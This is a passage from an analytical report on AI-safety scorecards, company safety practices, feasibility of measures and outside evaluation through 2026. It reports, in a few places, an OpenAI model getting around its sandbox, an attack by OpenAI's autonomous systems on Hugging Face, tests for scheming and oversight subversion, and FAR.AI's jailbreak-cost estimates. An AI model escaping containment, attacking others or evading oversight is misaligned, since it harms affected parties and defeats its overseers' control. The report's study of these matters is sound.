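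Some lists also leave out practices unrelated to what their author sees as the main danger. Because Stein-Perlman focuses on existential risk, AI Lab Watch has no category for users' privacy or for the environmental impact of training, which one survey respondent wanted companies to disclose. A narrow focus is reasonable if readers know about it.

Possible AI welfare is a more extreme case. One respondent wanted companies to limit the harm that could arise if AI systems turn out to be sentient or to deserve moral consideration. All four documents are about protecting people, so this had no obvious place in them. It could also conflict with some of their advice. Stein-Perlman suggests using simulated escapes to test whether a model is scheming, which means deceiving the model about its situation. If models had interests that mattered, there might be a moral reason not to run such tests. The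 tests could well be justified anyway, but a list that leaves out welfare doesn't help developers decide.

The lists left out some practices that did not yet seem pressing. Several leading companies used to ban military uses of their models, so military use was an unlikely subject for a survey in May 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The institute added an indicator covering companies' military partnerships and the safeguards on them. Anthropic's record is mixed. The company lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. But when an interviewer asked Amodei about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system.

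A list can also leave out a practice because of its scope. Stein-Perlman's list is for a company acting alone, so it excludes practices that work only if several companies adopt them. For example, one survey respondent wanted companies to tell each other about their computing clusters and training plans, so that none would race to catch up with a rival that wasn't ahead. A company that did this alone would reveal its plans and learn nothing in return, but a list for the whole industry could include the practice.

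### Whether to build at all

The largest omission, whether a company should build frontier AI at all, also comes from the question asked. Most of the lists assume that a company is building it and assess only how well it does so. Stein-Perlman makes this assumption explicit by addressing his list to companies "that will build very powerful AI systems".

The survey's statement on pausing came closest to questioning this, but a company that pauses normally expects to resume. One respondent went further and suggested that companies keep a viable way to turn back from AGI in case it can't be built safely, for example by building narrower models and applications. A company would need products that could support it without increasingly capable models, and investors who accepted that it might turn back. It would also have to avoid spending commitments that only AGI could repay, because these could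 make stopping unaffordable even for a company with an excellent pause policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed deals for $500 billion in computing power among his complaints about the company.

A company that gave up frontier AI would get no credit for it in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute selects companies that have built the most capable models and are still investing in new ones, so that company would eventually drop out of the ranking. The institute says it kept DeepSeek in the 2026 edition in recognition of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research".

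Only one item in the four documents, the index's indicator on endorsing the superintelligence statement, directly addresses whether to build. A better indicator would record whether a company has stated the conditions under which it would give up building AGI, and whether it could still afford to do so.

A commenter who welcomed AI Lab Watch at its launch hoped readers would not take a high score to mean that a company was responsible in any absolute sense. The commenter said the site only showed which companies behaved better than others, given that all of them were scaling towards AGI. The top-ranked company could still pose a risk to humanity that reasonable people would find unacceptable.

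A simple calculation shows what a ranking leaves out. Let *q* be the chance that a careful company is the first to build a very dangerous AI, *a* the risk of catastrophe if it is, and *b* the risk if a rival gets there first. Let *b′* be the risk if the careful company drops out and leaves the field to its rivals. Staying in the race lowers the overall risk only if

$$q\,a + (1 - q)\,b < b'$$

Suppose that *q* is 40%, *a* is 5% and *b* is 15% (all invented numbers). The left side is then 11%. If the rivals would be just as dangerous without the company, *b′* is 15% and the company should stay. But if they would move more slowly and carefully with one fewer competitor, *b′* might be 10%, and the company should leave. In both cases the company is three times as safe as its rivals and would come first in any good ranking. Scorecards provide some evidence on how *a* compares with *b*, but almost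 none on *b′*, the main point of disagreement about Anthropic.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The argument reached a much larger audience on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

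Among them were Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, who reviews companies for its index. Four months earlier, the index had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies. Their position is consistent with that ranking, because the best company can still be unsafe, and Anthropic's grade was only a C+. The institute had never accepted that the companies should be building these systems as fast as they could. Its *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) refers to its own call for a pause in March 2023.

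The statement's signatories include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They could not have agreed that nobody should build frontier AI, and the statement doesn't say that. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes their narrower shared complaint as a disconnect between the company's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI and consolidate power. The AI Safety Index also doesn't measure concentration of power, as the institute acknowledges.

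The statement also doesn't define a safe AI company, so readers can't tell whether any frontier developer could be one. If none could, the statement is an objection to the whole industry, and singling out Anthropic makes sense only because of how the company presents itself. At least one signatory, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, now runs another AI company and may have mixed motives, though the same can hardly be true of most of the thousand signatories.

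Its specific charges vary in accuracy. It says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges", but the largest change, in February 2026, was public, and Karnofsky published a long defence of it. "Quietly" better describes the 2025 change to the company's commitments on insider threats, because Anthropic made it days before a major release.

There is evidence both for and against the charge that Anthropic lobbied for self-serving regulation. In October 2026 the press obtained a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language and left out some that were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that a company that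 circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. But Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's safety law, SB 53, than the one that passed. If nobody had leaked the draft, outsiders would have had much less evidence for grading this conduct.

### The replies

Lists of advice for existing companies are worth writing, because no company will disband over a checklist, and someone who thinks nobody should build AGI can still want the model weights protected in the meantime. But that doesn't justify treating a high score as permission to build, or explain why the lists leave out keeping a way to turn back, which only an existing company can do.

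Anthropic argues that leaving the race would not make anyone safer. When the company dropped its pause commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). In terms of the calculation, he thinks *b′* is at least as high as the risk with Anthropic in the race.

In October 2026 Amodei gave a fuller version in a reply to Calvin, whose investigative work he said he admired. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He said this works far better when the company is at the frontier. If he is right, Anthropic's presence also makes its rivals safer, which lowers *b*. He listed sacrifices the company had made for safety in the previous year, including strict filters against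 help with biological weapons and the delayed release of Mythos. He called the computing deals ordinary business and conceded that the company could have handled some other matters better, including the draft bill.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by taking these steps, though he thinks other considerations compelled it to act in several cases. Large sacrifices are good evidence that a company cares about more than profit, but weaker evidence that its presence lowers the overall risk, because a sincere company can still speed up a race. Amodei's claim about influence would be easier to assess if someone traced which practices rivals had copied from Anthropic and whether those rivals would have adopted them anyway.

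After a researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Even if this comparison is accurate, it doesn't answer the accusation, because a company can have some of the best safeguards in its industry and still be gambling with people's lives.

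Nate Soares, who signed the statement, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He says he has no confident answer, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

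That duty would be easier to turn into a criterion than the question of whether to build. A grader could look at what a company has done to make a joint halt possible, such as supporting a treaty or paying for ways to verify compliance. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option to slow down or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither offered to move first, and that their proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. A company could usefully fill in those details even if its rivals ignored them.

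### What the items themselves leave out

The lists also rarely rank the practices they include by importance. The Future of Life Institute gives each company three or four recommendations in no stated order. Anthropic could replace its qualitative danger thresholds with numbers, skip the far harder step of restoring its pause commitment, and still say that it had followed some of the institute's advice.

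The lists contain few cost estimates, and people who know the field can disagree widely about how much a practice would cost. Stein-Perlman, for example, wants outside researchers to have deeper access to models, including the ability to fine-tune them. When two readers of his work argued in 2024 about what this would cost, one thought it could be extremely expensive if a company hadn't set up an efficient method. The other expected the cost to be trivial compared with the company's other computing costs, since a few thousand training examples are often enough for a test. Companies could settle such disputes by publishing their costs, and the lists could include this as a practice.

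Deadlines are also rare. Stein-Perlman does better than most, because he makes some actions due when AI reaches a certain capability, such as tripling the pace of research and development. But somebody has to notice when that happens. Calvin's list included the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If those tasks used to take 26% of the working time and now took none, while everything else went at its old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also speeds up the tasks that people lead, the speedup could be much higher. Outsiders can't tell from the published number how close the deadline is, and the company has an interest in saying that it is still some way off.

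The practices can also conflict. Companies should publish their safety research, but Stein-Perlman notes that some safeguards work better if their details stay secret, and that some safety research also makes models more capable. The survey's statements on publishing risk assessments and the results of outside scrutiny made exceptions for information that would be dangerous or would "unduly" reveal trade secrets. In practice, the company decides what is undue, because the statements did not specify who should.

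When he launched AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman said he could imagine a perfectly responsible company releasing a risky model because alerting people to the danger would do more good than the release did harm. He thought such a company should perhaps get full marks. But any company could claim that motive, so a criterion that accepted it would be nearly useless.

One suggestion from the survey respondents would at least limit who can settle such conflicts. Under it, a company would have internal controls to stop any single person or group from deploying an advanced system after its governance bodies had found it potentially harmful or illegal. The AI Safety Index comes closest to this when it advises OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

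## How to judge whether a practice is feasible

A company that doesn't want to follow a recommendation can always reply that it isn't feasible. The reply may be true, but "feasible" covers at least four separate questions:

- **Technology:** Does anyone know how to do it?
- **Cost:** Can one company afford it, in money and lost time?
- **Competitors:** Does it still do much good if rivals don't do it?
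- **Government:** Does it need powers or knowledge that only a state has?

The reason a practice is infeasible determines who has to act next. If nobody knows how to do it, it needs research. If it costs too much, the company's leaders and investors have to decide what they would give up for it. If it only works when rivals join in, someone has to broker an agreement. If it needs the powers of a state, officials or legislators have to act. When a company calls a practice infeasible without saying why, everyone can wait for someone else to act.

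Claims that a practice is too burdensome need particular care, because they depend on what a company is willing to give up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that making theft difficult for the best-resourced states seems "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". This claim is about companies that want to develop AI quickly, and a company willing to slow down as much as Stein-Perlman proposed could do more to prevent theft.

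### The obstacles named in 2023

Participants at the May 2023 workshop named obstacles that correspond to most of these questions. Those that made it hard to work out best practices were mainly gaps in knowledge, such as the lack of agreed criteria for audits. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, participants also mentioned disagreement about how soon AGI would arrive and uncertainty about how AI would affect the economy and national security.

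The paper's examples of obstacles to spreading a practice come from competitors and the law. Cost comes up only in comparison with rivals, which suggests that an industry-wide rule would make some expensive practices much easier to accept.

The participants also listed research that might remove the obstacles. They wanted to know how outsiders could examine a model without learning sensitive information, how a company could monitor use while respecting users' privacy, and what AI auditors could learn from other industries. They also asked how to design tests that could disprove a claim that an AI system is aligned. Several wanted enforcement, for instance by a third party that would check whether companies followed the agreed practices and could speak more freely than the companies' staff.

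Some gaps in knowledge remain. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should get as models improve.

### Six practices, four questions

The table applies the four questions to six practices from the lists. The answers are rough judgements, and several depend on how demanding the version of the practice is.

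| Practice | Technology | Cost for one company | Value if competitors don't join | Need for a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who customers are | Available | Affordable | Partial, since attackers can go elsewhere | None |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Available, but results are often ambiguous | Affordable | High | Low |
| Commissioning outside audits | Available for limited audits only | Probably affordable | Fairly high | Low, though a law could set a common standard |
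| Warning competitors before a release | Available | Very low | Low | Possibly, to settle antitrust worries |
| Extreme security | Not yet available | A large slowdown, at least | High, but rivals' models can still be stolen | Probably essential |
| Pausing development | Available | Affordable for weeks, very high for years | Low for a long pause | Probably essential for a long pause |

Customer checks are the easiest case. OpenAI called them a best practice in 2023, and no respondent to the expert survey disagreed with them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists user verification, staged deployment and tiered access among the ways to control access to a model. But someone whom one company turns away can try another, so a company can use customer checks to protect its own model without doing much to protect the public.

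Capability tests are affordable, but they often leave a company in Karnofsky's grey zone, unable to show that a model is either safe or dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reports that longer laboratory studies haven't settled the question for biological risks, especially because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. More money would help only a little, because the experiments themselves take a long time.

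**Outside audits.** According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks have been limited so far because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there are no standardised external audits. A company can give an auditor its records now, even though it can't create an audit standard alone.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require outside review of its risk reports until its models reach a very high level of capability, although the company is already trying such reviews out. Karnofsky also explains that an earlier commitment might have bound Anthropic to a review when no suitable reviewer was available, though he concedes that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower. This is a fair reason to be cautious about promising a review of every future report, but it would be a poor reason to put off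 a review this year, and Anthropic doesn't use it that way.

**Extreme security.** RAND judged that this level of security isn't currently possible in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think today's commercial security products can't defend any internet-connected system against a nation state. If they are right, a company can't solve the problem by buying more of these products. The think tank IFP has proposed a national sprint towards this level of security, which would put much of the responsibility on the US government.

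Even before the government has a plan, a company can do part of the work by refitting its data centres, as Stein-Perlman recommended.

He also argued on the AI Lab Watch blog that if someone steals the weights of a model that can speed up AI research, US companies can no longer keep their lead if they slow down alone. Agreements that depend on few groups having the technology also become impossible. A company that neglects security now may therefore be unable to pause later without losing its lead, so judging security and pausing separately underestimates the value of security.

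A short pause is clearly possible for one company. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped using a model internally after the model got around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Access resumed weeks later with new monitoring. OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reasonably objects that there was no formal standard for deciding when to resume. A company could write one with little effort.

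A pause of years is much harder, and whether it needs a government depends on what the other companies want. Let *J* be how much a rival values a joint pause, *R* how much it values a race in which nobody pauses, and *A* how much it values carrying on while the others stop. If *J* is the largest, the rival only needs good evidence that the others will stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma,

$$A > J > R$$

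and pausing alone is the worst outcome of all. Each company then prefers a joint pause to a race but is tempted to cheat, so they need an agreement that someone can check and enforce. If *R* is larger than *J*, the rival would turn down even a perfectly enforced agreement, and only a government could make it stop.

Karnofsky strongly doubts that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also see a pause as an opportunity. His observation shows that a company can't expect others to follow its example, which is enough for his case against promising to pause alone. It doesn't show that they would refuse a joint pause. To find that out, someone would have to offer them a joint pause with credible enforcement.

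He also argues that the company in the lead is the most credible one to propose ending the race without a winner, so a company that stops alone may lose influence along with its lead. But this argument applies equally well every year, so a company could keep waiting for a better moment and never make the proposal.

One compromise is an escape clause. Karnofsky suggested in earlier work that a company could promise to follow its rules unless someone who doesn't follow them is close to building a more capable model. This addresses competition openly, but the company has to know how capable its rivals' models are, which Karnofsky says is very hard, especially for models that rivals use only internally. The clause also has to be in the promise from the start. A commenter on his post recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding the company to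 the mast, with no such condition.

### Asking experts about feasibility

A low rating in the 2023 survey could mean that respondents thought a practice was useless or impossible. In 2024, researchers surveyed 76 domain experts on measures against systemic risks from general-purpose AI, such as risks to critical infrastructure and democratic processes, because there was little research on how effective and feasible these measures were.

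Asking experts to rate both effectiveness and feasibility is better than asking for a single rating of agreement. It distinguishes measures they consider effective but infeasible, which are good subjects for research, from those they consider feasible but ineffective, which can be dropped from the list. However, a single question about feasibility would still mix up the four kinds of feasibility. An expert on biological weapons may know whether a filter would stop a terrorist, but has no special knowledge of what the filter would cost or whether a competitor would copy it.

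*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines one practice in more detail, the thresholds at which a company must take further precautions. Of the 379 experts invited, most of them from a network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements about how to justify a threshold, who should set it, and what might go wrong, using the same scale of agreement as in 2023.

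Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also agreed that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a risk-based threshold, and that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, which makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed one. Most thought a company that crosses a threshold should say so publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they didn't agree on what else it should do.

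This is much more useful than 98% agreement with a general principle because it shows that experts can support a practice while doubting that anyone has the tools to carry it out properly. The researchers acknowledge that their results are still biased towards approval, because they never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea and may have implied that they were.

A larger and newer study covers risks but not practices. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's reasons and could change their answers. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against them. With "pragmatic mitigations"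 in place, only five risks were above 10%.

Competition between developers was not among those five, although its estimate without further measures was 16.6%. The experts apparently thought realistic steps could make this competition less dangerous, which is encouraging for practices that need competitors to cooperate. But they didn't rate the feasibility of particular steps, so a company can't use the result to choose between, say, a shared audit standard and an agreement to pause.

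The lists could borrow a distinction from Saeri and colleagues, who separate an actor's capability to deal with a risk from its obligation to do so, and both from whether harm follows if it fails to act. A developer may have the obligation to protect its model from foreign intelligence services without having the capability. In that case the recommendation to protect the model isn't mistaken, but it would be wrong to blame the company for everything it can't yet do.

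### What one developer already does

The best evidence that a practice is feasible is that a developer already follows it. This answers all four questions for that developer, which knew how to do it, could pay for it, and didn't wait for its competitors or a government. Anthropic, for example, says it put its current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons in place alone and at reasonable cost. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters.

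FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, relies entirely on this kind of evidence. It defines which attempts to bypass safeguards every frontier model should withstand, and FAR.AI based it only on defences that developers already use in their products. Companies usually describe their own safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor. The standard is meant to replace these descriptions with a minimum that anyone can apply to every frontier model. A government could, for instance, require it in purchasing contracts or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

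FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts to compare the four models. It counted a method as a universal jailbreak if the method got the model to help with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). It then estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find one.

FAR.AI estimated that it would cost more than $14,000 to find a method of attack that worked in every area against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood its attacks. Finding one for Grok 4.5, the weakest model, cost $58, or $24 for cyber attacks alone. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI says that a skilled attacker could probably find many more methods. It also held some attacks back and calls the standard a minimum, so passing doesn't certify that a model is secure.

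The gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to excuse. Two competitors did better than Google and xAI, whose models broke. This shows that some developers knew how to do better, and makes it hard to argue that doing so would ruin a company. Every weakness that FAR.AI found belonged to a known class with a known defence, and FAR.AI concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology".

For a smaller company, this goes a little too far. The strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. If building and maintaining them cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million. The smaller company could spend less, because copying safeguards costs less than inventing them and some expenses, such as running a filter on every query, grow with the number of customers. Even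 so, the safeguards may be a serious burden for it.

How much leeway a small company deserves depends on how dangerous it would be to relax the practice. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when its developer is short of money. If the developer can't afford the safeguards, it can leave out the dangerous capability or restrict who uses the model. Leeway makes more sense for practices such as publishing long reports, because a small company could publish simpler ones at little risk to anyone.

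Some companies would also have to change how they do business to adopt a practice. A developer of open models can't copy the filters and monitoring used on closed models without giving up open release, so the success of closed models doesn't prove that an open developer could meet the same standard.

Practices that are feasible separately may not be feasible together. One company may have the best audits, another the best security and a third the best whistleblowing policy, even if no company could do all three that well. This is a minor worry for FAR.AI's standard, since two models withstood every attack in its tests. It is more serious for a long list of practices drawn from many companies.

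The most important limit of a standard built from existing practice is that it can't require anything new. In May 2023 it could have required red teaming, which all three leading companies already did, but not a board risk committee, which none of them appeared to have. It also wouldn't help against a danger that no company has prepared for. FAR.AI plans to raise its standard as defences improve, but the leading companies would still decide how fast it rises. If they all stopped investing in some protection, there would soon be no current practice on which to base a requirement for it.

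### Items that nobody can meet yet

Some lists include aspirational items that no company can currently meet in full, such as extreme security and an audit that could rule out deliberate deception.

The argument for including infeasible practices is that the size of the risk doesn't depend on what companies can manage. A list limited to feasible practices could give the best company full marks while the most serious risks remained. Anthropic accepted this argument when it rewrote its policy. It could have defined the protections for more capable models so that they were easy to comply with, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Instead, it retained demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and its risk reports must discuss where its own measures fall short of them. It hopes that publicising the gap will help to change government policy.

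Karnofsky wants to keep such recommendations for the industry but prefers achievable goals for a single company. He thinks staff who aim at an unreachable target choose work that would make risk very low in theory instead of work that would reduce it now. For Anthropic's new roadmap, he and his colleagues asked the people who would have to do the work whether it was feasible.

He also believes that, in the current political climate, legislators will much more readily require what developers already do than what nobody does. If so, a modest practice that several companies adopt may become law sooner than an ambitious one that they only endorse. But a commenter on his post objected that companies don't have to accept political will as it is. If competition forces a company to give up something important to safety, the commenter argued, the company should say so loudly and tell the public that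 a pause is possible and desirable. This seems right for any practice that needs government action, since a company can ask for a law that it can't pass itself, and graders can check whether it has asked.

Another objection is that if aspirational items make every company fail, none has to be embarrassed and each can call the standard unrealistic. The AI Safety Index is evidence against this for a list as a whole. Its criteria are demanding, but only three of the nine companies failed in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute could still rank the leaders, putting OpenAI first in risk assessment and Anthropic first in the other five domains.

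The objection is much stronger for single items. On AI Lab Watch, a company that scored 3% for preventing scheming looked little worse than the best company, which scored 8%. The public can still learn from such scores that the whole industry is unprepared, but they put hardly any pressure on a particular company.

Splitting these items would solve much of the problem. A grader could mark a company down for not doing the part it can do now, and record separately what has to wait for research, rivals or a government. For extreme security, the company's part would include a published roadmap and suitable data centres. For a long pause, it would include a plan for managing staff and finances, and written conditions for resuming work.

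Companies may get credit for preparing to adopt a practice and then drop it when it becomes expensive. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, complained to the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that companies had backed away from promises to release new systems only with safety measures appropriate to their capabilities. Credit for preparation should therefore depend on things outsiders can inspect, such as a refitted data centre or a signed contract with an auditor, and should expire once a model reaches the capability the company was preparing for.

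## Which practices companies have adopted, dropped or been required to follow

By December 2026 the leading AI companies had adopted several of the practices that experts endorsed in a 2023 survey, and legislators had made parts of some of them compulsory. The companies had also promised one of the most expensive practices, pausing when a model becomes too dangerous, but had then withdrawn much of that promise. This section follows seven practices from the survey, with mean ratings from 1.88 to 0.97 on a scale from −2 to 2.

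### Three legal texts

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act, as quoted by METR, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but the company chooses the thresholds. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

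New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so companies are not yet required to follow it.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way for companies to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance in some other way.

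### Testing for dangerous capabilities

This practice, which had a mean of 1.88 in the survey, is the one companies have adopted most widely. In 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still developing such tests. By December 2025, nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared stated when or how often the company would run them. Coverage is uneven, though. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had published no data on whether its models could do AI research.

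The EU code requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California requires a company to describe its method and follow it, so a company with a weak method has little reason to improve it.

In 2025 Stein-Perlman found that companies' published evaluations mostly didn't support their claims that their models were safe. By late summer that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying instead that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. A company that says this needs evidence that its safeguards work, rather than tests that prove the model harmless.

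Companies still relied on the argument that their models weren't capable enough to automate AI research. Anthropic made that argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had saturated most of the autonomy tests, scoring too high for them to rule anything out. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. They could share a blind spot and were judging their own employer's product, though people who use a model every day may well judge it better than a benchmark can.

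METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which staff saw an unredacted version, found that the evidence was generally presented clearly but that more analysis would help in places. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

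So Stein-Perlman's finding still largely holds, even for a company that publishes more than most. The improvement is that an outside group with access to private evidence can now explain exactly where an argument falls short.

### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Outside audits had a mean score of 1.80. In 2023, only OpenAI had announced plans to commission them. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Companies could ask for redactions or withdraw, but METR reports that they removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

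In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. By then the public had learned details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use, and nobody can test these procedures by questioning a model.

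Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluators examine | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents, with about the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
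| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
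| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some |

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company equipment and office space. The categories of redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This arrangement comes fairly close to the near-term goal that Brundage and colleagues set for audits. However, METR has no agreed standard to audit against. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who answered the 2023 survey, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

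OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff work unpaid at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is the most serious limit, because the case for embedding evaluators is that danger can arise before release. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

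Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay at OpenAI, in which a team of six spent four months there. Apollo's staff can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can disclose that it declined. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

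Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but a weaker one given that OpenAI had promised employee-like access two months earlier.

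*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company broke its own rules. Small restrictions can matter too. METR's review of OpenAI's testing methods (METR, 2025) originally compared a published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clearer danger thresholds. OpenAI had METR remove the comparison because it considered the draft confidential. METR says the removal didn't change its conclusions.

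Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares office space with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's conduct offers some reassurance about its independence. Its November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development caused alarm and, as NPR reports, contributed to calls for new regulation, which a captured auditor would probably have avoided. Gyges's point about authority is still correct, because METR can't make Anthropic act on the findings it publishes.

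Legal requirements for outside evaluation lag well behind the practice. California requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU code calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, except in some cases, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Illinois's yearly audits don't start until 2028.

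### Reporting incidents

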